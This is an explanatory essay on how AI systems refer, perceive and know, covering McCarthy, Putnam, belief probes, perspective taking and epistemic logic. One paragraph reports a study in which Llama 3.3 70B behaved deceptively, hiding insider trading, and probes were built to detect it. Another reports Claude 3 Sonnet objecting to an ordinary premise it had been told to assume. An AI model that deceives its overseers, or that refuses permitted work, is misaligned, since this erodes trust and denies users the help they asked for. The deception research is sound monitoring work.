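A designer is likely to reply that the robot's arm goes to the red block when someone says "B3". The camera and motors connect the name to that block, however anyone reinterprets the list of sentences. Putnam answered that this reply is just more theory, and that one can also reinterpret its words, such as "connect". David Lewis, among others, thought this missed the point, because the designer is proposing that the connection itself fixes the reference, and the sentence about the connection only reports it.

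The third-person view helps the designer here because he can describe the robot in his own language without reinterpreting his own words. He can say that the order "Fetch B3" sends the arm to the red block. Someone who insists that "B3" refers to the green block has to say that the robot always fetches the wrong block, or that "fetch" in the robot's language means fetching a block's partner. The designer has good reason to reject both. But Putnam can then ask what the designer's own phrase "the red block" refers to, and the designer can't answer that by describing the robot.

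### The length of a cryptogram

In the 2006 article, McCarthy claims that a robot that interacts with the world in a sufficiently complex way has an essentially unique interpretation of the part of the world it interacts with. He regards this as an empirical proposition and thinks that many philosophers, including Putnam, take its opposite for granted, but he doesn't discuss the permutation argument. As in 1982, his evidence is the letter-substitution cipher. XYZ could stand for "cat" or "dog", but he says that a cryptogram of an English sentence usually has a unique solution if it is longer than 21 letters (his earlier figure was 30).

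The key to such a cipher is an ordering of the alphabet. There are 26! orderings, so picking one takes log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits of information. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. If English really carries about 1.5 bits a letter, the other 3.2 are redundancy, which a codebreaker can use to detect wrong keys. After *n* letters, about 2^(88.4 − 3.2*n*) wrong keys should still produce passable English. This number falls to one when

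*n* = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6,

or at about 28 letters. The textbook *Cryptography* calls this length the unicity distance, and warns that the estimate behind it may be inaccurate for short texts.

McCarthy cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on the redundancy of English. In 1949, Shannon estimated about 27 letters for this cipher, and he thought experiments put the figure between 20 and 30. The close match with 28 is partly luck, because Shannon assumed a redundancy of only about 2.3 bits a letter, which would give 38 letters with the full key. He then lowered the estimate because a short message doesn't use the whole alphabet, so part of the key doesn't matter.

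*Information Theory* (2005), a set of course notes, makes the same correction. A 30-letter message contains on average only 14 different letters, which reduces the key to 59.5 bits. With a redundancy of 2.7 bits per letter, the answer is 22 letters. A 20-letter message contains on average 12 different letters, which lowers the answer to 19. McCarthy's figure of 21 is therefore well below the simple calculation but reasonable for actual messages.

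None of these figures refutes Putnam's argument. A longer text helps a codebreaker because a wrong key turns the extra letters into nonsense, but extra true sentences don't help against the permutation, because it adjusts the predicates so that those sentences also come out true. Shannon had described ciphers with the same property. If the letters of a language were all equally likely and independent of each other, the language would have no redundancy, so every key would produce an acceptable message and no amount of text would single out the right one.

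McCarthy's claim seems much more plausible if something other than the sentences determines what the predicates apply to. Suppose the camera determines which things "red" applies to. Then exchanging the names makes "B3 is red" false, so that one sentence rules out the exchange. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign ten names to ten blocks, so 22 yes-or-no facts would be enough to identify the right one if each halved the number of assignments left. In this case, more interaction does narrow down which block each name refers to, except among blocks that the robot can't tell apart.

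McCarthy admits that redundancy is much harder to quantify in a robot's dealings with the world than in English, and he gives no figure for it. His earlier preference for short translation rules can't replace the camera, because "exchange the two blocks, then read as usual" is also a very short rule. So the analogy gives a designer some confidence that a robot's terms have one sensible reading, but only if the robot is already well connected to the world.

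### Reading beliefs out of a network

McCarthy's robot stores its beliefs as sentences, so the designer can at least find a belief before asking what it refers to. A trained neural network has no part of its memory marked BELIEFS. A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists layer by layer, then uses the last token's list to predict the next token. Researchers look for beliefs in these lists with a probe, a small model trained to read a piece of information out of a network's internal activity.

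They start with a collection of statements that they know to be true or false. They run the network on each statement and record the list of numbers, *h*, at some layer after the last token. Then they fit the probe. A common kind has a weight for each number, together written *w*, and a constant *b*, and computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* so that the result is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Finally, they test the probe on statements it was not fitted to. The probe receives only *h*, not the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

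A high score shows that the network's activity carries information that separates the true statements in the collection from the false ones, but this information need not be about truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported high scores for probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50%. The probes were detecting some information in the network, but the researchers had been wrong about what it stood for, as a designer would be who mistook a robot's term for the nearest block for its name for B3.

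### When the reading counts as a belief

To avoid such mistakes, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly true on questions whose answers the network ought to know and the researchers do know. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because true beliefs should help to explain why the network performs well. It can't define belief in general because, as they note, whoever controls the training data can act like Descartes's demon and give a network very inaccurate beliefs, however well it reasons from its evidence. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reasonableness is harder to test. They propose starting with accuracy and then looking for systematically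 false beliefs. McCarthy's designer would need that second step soon, since he wants to repair the robot policeman that believes 20.

Coherence requires, among other things, that a network that strongly believes the cup is to the right of the dog also believes the dog is to the left of the cup. In 2022, Burns and colleagues built a method that relied mainly on consistency between answers, so it didn't need statements labeled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile. Coherence doesn't single out truth, because too many other properties are coherent, including truth in some other possible world. This is the standard objection to the coherence theory of truth, and it matters in practice for anyone building a probe.

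Uniformity means that the same way of reading the network works for cities, numbers and job applicants. Without it, researchers could learn little about the unsettled questions they care about from a probe tested on settled ones. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in the network's activity that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

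Use requires the network to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, they have evidence that it was using the belief. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use in its decision.

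Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar pair of tests from theories of mental content. One looks at the *information* a state carries about what causes it, and the other at how the system then *uses* that state. He wants researchers to look for whole propositions, because finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a network doesn't distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". He also wants them to look for the system's attitude to each proposition, because the system might believe it or have it as a goal. Like McCarthy, he is willing to start with a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it has a mind.

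Chalmers's best example of the two tests together is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in 2023. Their probes could detect from the network's activity whether there was a black tile on square e4. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Later Othello networks studied by Vafa and colleagues could find legal moves without representing the board correctly, which is a reason for caution. Chalmers adds that researchers can train a probe in a game or a made-up miniature world because they know which propositions are true there. This is much harder in realistic cases.

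Ordinary probes also need separate training for each proposition. Feng and colleagues (2024), whose work Chalmers describes, partly avoided this by finding names and countries separately and then detecting which ones the network had linked. Their method produces a list of items such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), which begins to resemble the sentences in McCarthy's robot. Chalmers would like a "thought log" that records all of a system's important beliefs, goals and probabilities over time, and he expects building one to take decades.

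Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, reported high scores on the narrower task of detecting deception. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and tested them on cases where it behaved deceptively, such as by hiding insider trading. Given one deceptive and one honest response, the probe gave the deceptive one the higher score between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. At a setting that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. The probe also wasn't designed to identify what the model took to be true, and a probe may detect a lie without doing so.

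*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) argues that "mechanical minds" can't form beliefs because they have no evidence that relates to reality, and no preferences or private beliefs to weigh it with. The first reason has some force against a model that has only processed text, but much less against a robot policeman with a radar gun. A related argument is that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that natural selection favoured leaving descendants, yet people came to track the truth at least some of the time.

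However well a probe is trained, it can't always determine what a system refers to from the system's internal state alone. In a 1975 thought experiment, Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there who is exactly like you inside refers to that other liquid when he says "water". McCarthy, who knew the essay, thought that a robot could mostly work in contexts where such cases don't come up, provided that it could step outside those contexts when they do. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions like "the clear liquid around here".

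The case is plausible for the traffic police. Two robots of the same model, on two similar roads, could be in exactly the same internal state while each highlights a different grey BMW, so a probe would give the same reading for both. An observer has to trace the light from each robot's camera back to the road to find out which car its belief is about.

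## What an agent perceives

In the article with the traffic stop, McCarthy also describes a man who sees a dog. He asks whether seeing is a relation between the man and the dog or between the man and an appearance of a dog. Some philosophers say that it must be the appearance, because the man may really be looking at a hologram or a picture. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Looking at a perfect hologram of a dog is exactly like looking at a dog.
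- There is no dog in the hologram, so the man must be seeing something else, namely an appearance.
- If two experiences are exactly alike, the man sees the same kind of thing in both.
- So he sees only an appearance even when there is a dog.

The third step is the weak one. J. L. Austin attacked it in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), asking why seeing one sort of thing shouldn't sometimes be exactly like seeing another. A piece of soap can look just like a lemon, but this doesn't make them the same kind of thing.

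McCarthy doesn't dispute any particular step. He says that AI needs the relations between the man and the dog, between the man and the appearance, and between dogs and their appearances, and that none of them has to be the most fundamental. Suppose a delivery robot stops in front of a van with a life-size picture of a dog on its side. An engineer who considered only the relation between robots and dogs could say that the robot saw no dog, but not why it stopped. If he considered only the relation between the robot and the appearance, he would find nothing to repair, because the robot responded correctly to its camera image. To fix the fault, he needs to know how dogs and pictures of dogs produce appearances. For example, a picture gets narrower as the robot drives round it and never shows the dog's other side.

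This won't satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what the man is *directly* aware of. But the designer doesn't need to know that, and he would lose something useful by giving up any of the three relations.

### Seeing a thing and seeing that something is so

A man who mistakes a dog for a wolf still sees the dog, but he doesn't see *that* it is a dog. Seeing a thing doesn't require any particular belief about it, but seeing that something is so requires knowing that it is so. Fred Dretske built a theory of perception on this distinction in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969).

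Jon Barwise and John Perry drew a similar distinction from grammar in *Situations and Attitudes* (1983). "The policeman saw the driver pass the BMW" reports an event he saw, while "the policeman saw that the driver passed the BMW" reports what he saw to be the case. If the driver is the mayor's brother, it follows from the first sentence that the policeman saw the mayor's brother pass the BMW, whether or not he recognised him. It doesn't follow from the second that he saw *that* the mayor's brother passed it. An observer can therefore use his own descriptions when he reports which things and events someone saw, but he has to be as careful as with Kepler and the number of planets when he reports what someone saw to be the case.

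An agent can also see that something is true of an object without seeing the object. If headlights had lit up the barn in the driver's excuse, he would have seen that a car was coming before he could see the car. Anyone working out what the driver could have noticed has to consider the barn as well as the road.

### Sight distance over a crest

For the road itself, an observer can do the calculation without having been there. Suppose the top of the hill is an arc of a circle with radius *R* = 2,000 m, and the driver's eyes are *h* = 1.08 m above the road, which is the height that American road designers assume. His lowest line of sight just touches the road surface. The distance from his eyes to that point is one side of a right-angled triangle, so

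*d* = √((*R* + *h*)² − *R*²) ≈ √(2*Rh*) = √(2 × 2000 × 1.08) ≈ 65.7 m.

A target on the other side that is also 1.08 m high comes into view when it is the same distance beyond that point, so the total sight distance is 2 × 65.7, or about 131 m.

If the driver is doing 75 mph and another car is coming towards him at 60, they approach each other at 135 mph, or about 60.4 metres per second, and cover 131 m in about 2.2 seconds. For a lorry 4 m high, the second part of the distance is √(2 × 2000 × 4), or about 126 m, so the driver could see its top from 192 m away. At the same speeds, they would meet about 3.2 seconds later.

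The calculation gives an upper limit on what the driver saw. It shows that he could not have seen an oncoming car of that height 200 m away, but it doesn't show that he saw one at 100 m, since he might have been looking in his mirror. Because a line of sight works in both directions, the two drivers would first have been able to see each other's eyes at the same moment.

### A speed on a display

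The policeman typically relies on his radar, McCarthy says, although he is unlikely to know much of the science behind it. The radar sends out radio waves and measures how far the frequency of the echo has shifted. This shift depends on how fast the distance between the car and the radar is changing, not on how fast the car is moving along the road. If the beam makes an angle θ with the car's path, the display shows

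reading = true speed × cos θ.

At 20 degrees, a car doing 75 mph gives a reading of 75 × 0.94, or about 70.5.

Suppose the policeman stands 10 m to one side of the car's path. When the car is still 100 m up the road, the angle is less than 6 degrees and the display shows 74.6. About two seconds later the angle has reached 20 degrees and the display shows 70.5. The car seems to have slowed by 4 mph, but its speed hasn't changed. A robot policeman that treated the display as the speed would wrongly believe the driver had braked.

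McCarthy's three relations apply here too. The policeman is related to the display, which he sees, and to the car's speed, which he learns about from the display. The display is related to the speed by the cosine rule. Someone who knows the rule and the angle can calculate the true speed of 75. Someone who knows only that the angle can only lower the reading can still conclude, if the radar is working, that the car was doing at least 70.5, which may be enough for a speeding ticket.

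### McCarthy's puzzle

Engineers had already worked out the cosine rule when the policeman got his radar, but McCarthy also wanted machines that could discover such a relation for themselves, from appearances alone. Grossman (2006) reports in *The elephant in the dark* that McCarthy told students at Imperial College London that most machine learning research had been about classifying appearances, and that robots would have to infer how appearances are related to reality. One of his examples was John Dalton, who proposed atoms to explain what chemists could observe.

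In 1999 McCarthy proposed a puzzle in which the solver is given an outward appearance and has to work out the three-dimensional object behind it. *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI* refers to this puzzle in its entry on reality and appearance. In a talk, McCarthy described some recent progress on it with Stephen Muggleton and Ramon Otero. Afterward, members of the audience discussed how to build the object, which had arcs that turned exactly one stop in each direction. Grossman couldn't see how to make the arcs stop. She was imagining cardboard circles and a paper fastener, while the others were imagining Meccano, a metal construction toy.

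A much simpler puzzle shows what is hard about this. Behind a screen with one small window is a wheel with four sectors, coloured red, green, blue and red. Pressing a button turns the wheel by one sector. Someone who keeps pressing sees

red, green, blue, red, red, green, blue, red, red, ...

After red, the next colour is sometimes green and sometimes red, so the colour in the window doesn't determine what comes next. A learner could handle this by remembering the last two colours. Blue then red is always followed by red, and red then red is always followed by green. This rule correctly predicts the colour after every press without any reference to a wheel.

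A learner that infers the wheel makes the same predictions as the two-colour rule. It can also predict the colour at a second window cut opposite the first, and the order of the colours if someone turns the wheel backwards. The two-colour rule covers neither case. Unlike in McCarthy's Life example, the rule about appearances is the simpler theory here, but the wheel is preferable because it applies to more situations.

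Not every program needs the distinction. A chess program that receives its opponent's moves as typed text needs no other access to reality. A robot that plays by looking at a board has to work on two levels, one where a knight is on f3 and another where a piece of carved wood stands slightly off the centre of a square and faces sideways.

McCarthy told the students that even someone who rejects reality can accept a "relative reality" for designing and debugging robots. The wheel is real relative to the learner because the person who built the puzzle can look behind the screen.

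### Perspective functions

The sight-distance formula uses the positions of two vehicles to determine whether one driver can see the other. In *What you get is what you see*, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2019) let a planner use calculations like this. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and in their work the goal can be about what somebody knows.

They describe the world as a list of variables with values, which they call a state. Each agent *i* has a perspective function *f*ᵢ, which takes a state and returns the part of it that the agent can see. For example, consider the state

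*s* = [oncoming car's distance = 200 m, BMW's distance = 10 m, speedometer = 75].

If the driver's function includes the 131 m limit, it returns

*f*(*s*) = [BMW's distance = 10 m, speedometer = 75].

When the oncoming car is 120 m away, its distance will be in the result too.

An agent sees a variable if the variable is in the part that its function returns. It sees a statement if it sees every variable the statement mentions, and it knows the statement if the statement is also true. So seeing a statement means knowing *whether* it is true. This notion is narrower than Dretske's seeing of things, because an agent that sees a variable automatically gets the right value. A model of someone who mistook a dog for a wolf would need separate variables for the animal's shape and species, and the person's function would have to leave out the species.

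The planner applies the functions one after the other to find out what one agent can tell about another's view. Hu and colleagues give the example of two cameras 5.2 units apart, each with a 60-degree field of view, and an object halfway between them. Each camera sees the object and sees that the other camera sees it. The object's position is therefore common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. To establish this, the planner keeps only the variables that every agent sees, applies the functions to what is left, and repeats until no more variables drop out. This never takes more rounds than there are variables.

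The planner calls these functions only when it needs an answer. Many earlier planners first generated statements about who knows what, which can grow exponentially in number. Modellers can also write the functions in an ordinary programming language, so they can include any geometry they want. Hu and colleagues report that their planner scaled significantly better than the leading planner they compared it with.

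One drawback is that the model can't represent either-or knowledge. A driver who sees a single headlight may know that either a motorcycle or a car with a broken lamp is coming. But in the model, his function must either include the type of vehicle, in which case he knows which it is, or leave it out, and then he knows nothing about the type.

The basic model also can't express the earlier example of the licence, where the policeman is sure that the driver knows the answer but doesn't know it himself. The planner computes the policeman's view of the driver's view by applying the driver's function to what the policeman sees, so the result can't contain anything that the policeman doesn't see. Hu and colleagues point out that a modeller can instead represent several possible states inside the planning language, but this makes the model less simple.

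Perspective functions also can't represent illusions such as holograms. Each function returns a part of the actual state, so an agent may miss something but can't see anything that isn't there. In McCarthy's terms, the model includes the relation between the man and the dog but omits appearances. A modeller could add the radar display as a separate variable, with a rule connecting it to the speed. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) extends the approach from knowledge to the beliefs of groups.

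### Whether vision-language models can take another's view

Hu's planner is given every position and direction as a number, whereas a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, has to get them from a picture. Researchers have tested whether such models can work out what somebody in the picture sees, using a distinction from developmental psychology. Level 1 perspective taking means judging whether a person can see a thing, and Level 2 means judging how the thing looks or where it lies from that person's position. Children manage Level 1 earlier. Adults make Level 1 judgements quickly, but take longer over Level 2 the more the other person's direction differs from their own.

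Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, built 144 LEGO scenes, each with one minifigure and one object. They asked nine models whether the figure could see the object, and where the object was from the figure's point of view. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was correct 87.5% of the time on visibility and 59% on location. The other eight scored between 39% and 59% on visibility, where guessing would give 50%, and between 20% and 40% on location, where guessing would give about 32%. The study had no separate human test, but the three research assistants who prepared the answers agreed with each other more than 99% of the time before discussing them. Claude 3 Sonnet had one of the lowest scores because, in 39 of the scenes, it objected that a minifigure can't really see, although the question told it to assume that this one could.

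Much of the difficulty was in telling which way the figure was facing. GPT-4o got this right 73% of the time, and the other models did worse. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pictures of a person seen from above, with a number or letter on the floor. The person might see a 6 where the viewer saw a 9. Pilot tests showed the same difficulty, so they added an arrow to each picture to show the person's line of sight.

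Even with the arrow, the results depended heavily on which way the person faced. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, was 99% accurate on whether the person saw the symbol when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer, 98% when the person faced nearly the opposite way, and 81–83% in between. Its accuracy on which symbol the person saw was 45% for similar directions, 57% for opposite directions and about 30% in between.

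Prunty and colleagues think the reasoning models were swapping left and right, or turning the symbol upside down, whenever the person faced the other way. This shortcut fails at other angles. If the person is at the centre of the picture, facing its right-hand edge, everything in front of him is on the right of the picture, but whether it is on *his* left or right depends on whether it is in the upper or lower half. For these objects, repeating the viewer's answer always gives "right" and swapping it always gives "left", so each method is correct half the time if the objects are evenly spread.

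In their other test, a "director" stands behind a shelf with 16 compartments, some of which have a solid back that hides the contents from him. He asks for an item by its position from his point of view, such as the rightmost blue item. The model has to reverse left and right and ignore items he can't see. On requests that used positions like this, o3, the strongest of the four models, was correct 97% of the time when no hidden item could cause confusion and 37% when one could. The results were similar when the researchers described the shelf in text instead of a picture, so misreading the picture can't be the whole explanation. Adults also make mistakes on this task. Boaz Keysar and colleagues used it in 2003 to argue that adults often fail to apply what they know about other people's minds.

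Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the worst scores, in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*. They showed 103 models a card with characters on it and a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey saw. The average score was 9%, where guessing would give 25%, and in 76% of cases the model chose what the camera saw. But the scoring is doubtful, because they counted the characters rotated by 180 degrees as correct, so "pond" became "puod". That is right for a card lying flat on a table between two people, but they describe their card as upright, with the monkey facing its back. The monkey would then see a blank sheet or, if the card were transparent, a mirror image. The 9% is therefore hard to interpret. The 76% is more informative, since the monkey wouldn't read "pond" in any of these cases.

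Twenty-four of the models also did the parts of the task separately. Most could detect that the monkey's view was different but couldn't work out what it was. They detected the difference 90% of the time, but when they only had to rotate the characters, they were correct just 26% of the time.

Many of these models are now old, and newer ones have been tested mainly on other tasks. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61% overall on a broad set of spatial problems, compared with 88% for people. The widest gap between people and the best model, 51 points, was on the problems labelled "Perspective". In *SpatialSkill* (2026), the best model scored 52% on perspective taking in city scenes, and people scored 87%. In both papers, the perspective may be that of a different camera position rather than another person, so the scores are only indirect evidence about social situations.

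Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Contextual Observer Grounding*, tested newer models on a speaker's point of view. A model received up to 30 pictures of a simulated house and a sentence such as "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed." It had to mark where the book would be, although the pictures didn't show the book. GPT-5.4 missed by an average of 0.315 of the picture's width. When the sentence also named the lamp that the speaker was standing at, the error was almost the same, 0.311. When the model got a single picture taken from the speaker's position, the error fell to 0.189. So stating the speaker's position helped very little without a picture of the view from there. Some of the improvement may be due to having one picture instead of up to 30, and "to the left of the bed" doesn't specify an exact point, so even a person would not score zero.

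*LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that models did much better when the missing information was drawn into the picture, as three arrows on the person or object whose view was in question, pointing to its front, its left and upwards. The researchers then trained two small open models to predict where these arrows should go, have a simple program draw them, and look at the picture again before answering. This improved both models on several tests of perspective taking. Scores dropped when the researchers disturbed the arrows, which is good evidence that the models were using them.

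## What an agent knows

The driver who sees a single headlight, and can't tell a motorcycle from a car with a broken lamp, was a problem for Hu and colleagues' planner. Computer scientists usually deal with such cases through possible states. A possible state is one complete way things might be, as far as the model in use distinguishes them. Part of it is the agent's local state, which is whatever the agent has inside it, such as its memory and sensor readings. The agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every possible state that shares its present local state. If *S* is the set of possible states and ℓ(*s*) is the agent's local state in *s*, then

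the agent knows *p* in state *s* if and only if *p* is true in every *s*′ in *S* with ℓ(*s*′) = ℓ(*s*).

In some of the states in which the driver sees one headlight, a motorcycle is coming, and in others a car is. He knows that something is coming because that is true in all of them, but he doesn't know that it is a motorcycle.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who analysed knowledge in 1962 in terms of the possible worlds that a person can't rule out. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses applied it to networks of computers in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, and later wrote a standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi. For Halpern and Moses, the possible worlds are moments in the possible runs of a system. A computer can't distinguish two moments if it has the same "view" at both, and the modeller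 decides what the view includes.

This is a third-person definition. An observer sets up the possible states, and the agent doesn't have to compute or report anything, or be aware that it knows. Halpern and Moses point out that even a machine that is always in the same local state knows every fact that is true throughout the system. A rock would therefore know these facts too. If rocks in the model get warm only by lying in the sun, a warm rock also knows that the sun has been shining. McCarthy had a more demanding notion in mind, under which rocks have no beliefs.

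### A radar with an error of 2 mph

Suppose a radar's reading is always within 2 mph of the car's true speed, and the policeman points it straight along the road, so that the angle doesn't matter. If it shows *r*, the car's speed is between *r* − 2 and *r* + 2. The radar therefore knows that the car is going faster than some limit *L* exactly when *r* − 2 is greater than *L*.

| Reading (mph) | Possible speeds (mph) | Knows "above 70"? | Knows "above 74"? |
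|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 69 to 73 | No | No |
| 73 | 71 to 75 | Yes | No |
| 75 | 73 to 77 | Yes | No |
| 77 | 75 to 79 | Yes | Yes |

At a reading of 75, the radar doesn't know "above 74" because a car doing 73.5 could have produced the same reading. Even if the car is actually doing 76, and the statement is therefore true, the radar's local state doesn't guarantee it. A lucky guess isn't knowledge for the same reason. *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge* (Haas, 1983) mentions somebody who correctly predicts that a horse will win at odds of 30 to 1. His local state before the race would have been the same if the horse had been going to lose.

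A car doing 73 mph is breaking a 70 mph limit, but the radar may show 71, in which case it does not know that the car is speeding. The policeman can be sure in advance that the radar will know only if the car is doing more than 74, because the reading is then always above 72.

The answer also depends on what counts as the radar's view. Suppose it shows 77 and then 75 while the car keeps a constant speed. The first reading means the speed is between 75 and 79, and the second means it is between 73 and 77, so together they narrow it to between 75 and 77. A radar that keeps both readings knows that the car is above 74, while one that keeps only the latest does not. Halpern and Moses describe both choices. A machine never forgets if its view is the complete history of what it has observed, but it may forget if its view is only its present local state, because different histories can lead to the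 same state.

A strict limit on the error is an idealisation. Suppose instead that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mph. About 95% of readings would still be within 2 mph of the true speed, but no error would be impossible, so at a reading of 75 mph the radar would no longer know that the car was above 70. The chance of a reading at least 5 mph too high is about one in 3.5 million. A designer would reasonably ignore that chance, but doing so means choosing which states to leave out.

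The radar doesn't need to contain the sentence "above 70". Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this approach with the usual one in AI at the time, in which a machine knows a fact only if it stores the fact as a sentence or can derive it from sentences it stores. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, defined knowledge as a correlation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. According to the overview *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the designer writes down what an agent should know in a logic of knowledge, then compiles this into a digital machine that contains no symbolic expressions and is guaranteed to respond within a fixed time. Only the designer needs to reason about knowledge. This fits McCarthy's claim about method very well, but his other two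 claims require a machine that can think about what others know, which this approach doesn't provide.

### The other car

In the radar's table, the reading always comes from the car in question. On a busy road, it might come from a lorry just behind. A possible state is therefore that the radar shows 75, the lorry is doing 75 and the car is doing 60. Once the observer adds this state to the table, the radar no longer knows that the car is doing more than 70, only that some vehicle in its beam is.

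If the observer leaves that state out and it is the actual one, he will say that the radar knows something false. Formally, everything an agent knows is true, because the actual state is always one of those that share the agent's present local state. This holds only if the observer's set includes the actual state.

The omission matters even when it leads to no false statement. Suppose the car and the lorry are both doing 75 and the reading comes from the lorry. The policeman has a true belief about the car's speed, and a good reason for it, since his radar is working properly. Most people would still deny that he knows the speed. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963 as a problem for the view that knowledge is justified true belief. If the model includes the lorry, the definition also implies that the policeman doesn't know the car's speed, because the radar would have shown 75 even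 if the car had been doing 60.

An observer who counts every state he can imagine as possible must conclude that no radar knows anything about traffic, because Descartes's demon could make the radar show 75 with no car on the road. The definition therefore turns the sceptic's question into one about which states to include, but doesn't answer it. Halpern and Moses include only the runs that fit their assumptions about how the system works and how it can interact with its surroundings. The traffic police would have to ask how the radar picks up vehicles and how busy the road is. A designer who doesn't like the answer can improve the machine, for example by adding a camera that detects whether more than one vehicle is in the beam.

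The definition is also much stricter than the usual tests of neural networks. Even if a probe reads a fact correctly from a network's activity 95% of the time, that doesn't show that the network knows the fact under this definition, which allows no possible exceptions.

### Two safes with one combination

McCarthy's own method relies on the separate terms for things and concepts that he used for Kepler and the number of planets. In his 1977 lecture, McCarthy introduced the method with two safes that happen to have the same combination:

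combination(safe1) = "45-25-17"

combination(safe2) = "45-25-17"

Pat knows the combination of safe1. The obvious way to write this is

knows(pat, combination(safe1)).

But ordinary logic lets us replace any term with an equal one, and combination(safe1) and combination(safe2) are equal. We could therefore conclude

knows(pat, combination(safe2)),

which may well be false, as Pat may never have heard of the other safe. (Pat could open it by trying the same numbers, but has no reason to do so.)

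McCarthy blocks the replacement by making knowledge a relation between a person and a concept. He writes concepts with capital letters. Safe1 is the concept of safe1, and the function Combination takes the concept of a safe to the concept of its combination. The facts about Pat are now

knows(pat, Combination(Safe1))

Combination(Safe1) ≠ Combination(Safe2).

Since the two concepts aren't equal, we can't replace one with the other. McCarthy connects concepts to things with a function den, short for "denotation", so that den(Safe1) = safe1. He also requires that, for the concept *S* of any safe,

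combination(den(*S*)) = den(Combination(*S*)).

It follows that den(Combination(Safe1)) = den(Combination(Safe2)), because both concepts stand for 45-25-17. This equality is between strings of digits, but the second argument of "knows" is a concept, so the equality doesn't imply that an agent who knows one safe's combination knows the other's.

Possible states block the same inference in another way. In every state that Pat can't rule out, the combination of safe1 is 45-25-17, but the combination of safe2 varies. Haas describes Robert Moore's rule that a person knows what something is if it is the same thing in all of these states.

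Haas also found a case where Moore's rule gives the wrong answer. Someone who knows only that Mary's telephone number is six times thirty-one squared can't dial it yet. But six times thirty-one squared is 5766 in every possible state, so by Moore's rule that person already knows what her number is. McCarthy's method can treat "six times thirty-one squared" and "5766" as different concepts of the same number, and a person may have one concept without the other.

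McCarthy preferred concepts to modal logic, the more popular solution. Modal logic adds an operator for "Pat knows that" and forbids replacing a term with an equal one inside it. AI would need similar operators for belief, wanting and necessity, and he expected a system with all of them to become extremely complex. With concepts, he could keep standard logic. He could also treat propositions as objects, which let him express that Pat knows whether Mike knows the combination. He admitted that it was ugly to have both a person, mike, and a concept of him, Mike.

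A more serious drawback is that somebody has to tell the program which concepts differ and what Pat knows. With possible states, an observer can work out what an agent knows from its situation, as with the radar. He can also show that the agent doesn't know something by finding one possible state in which it is false. McCarthy saw that a robot needs to be able to show this about itself. If it can't open a safe, it should be able to conclude that more thinking won't produce the combination, and start looking for the combination elsewhere. He compared this to asking a reader whether the President is currently standing, sitting or lying down. The reader says that he doesn't know, and doesn't respond to a suggestion to think harder. McCarthy hoped to capture this with circumscription, a form of nonmonotonic reasoning in which a program assumes that the only things of a certain kind are those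 it can show to be of that kind. But he didn't yet have an adequate way to apply it to knowledge.

### Three beliefs for a thermostat

Both methods leave out mistaken beliefs, because nobody can know something false. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) described machines that may be wrong using a predicate B(*s*, *p*), which is true when the machine, in state *s*, believes the sentence *p*. The observer picks the language of these sentences for his own convenience, so he can describe the beliefs of a dog or a corporation without supposing that it thinks in English.

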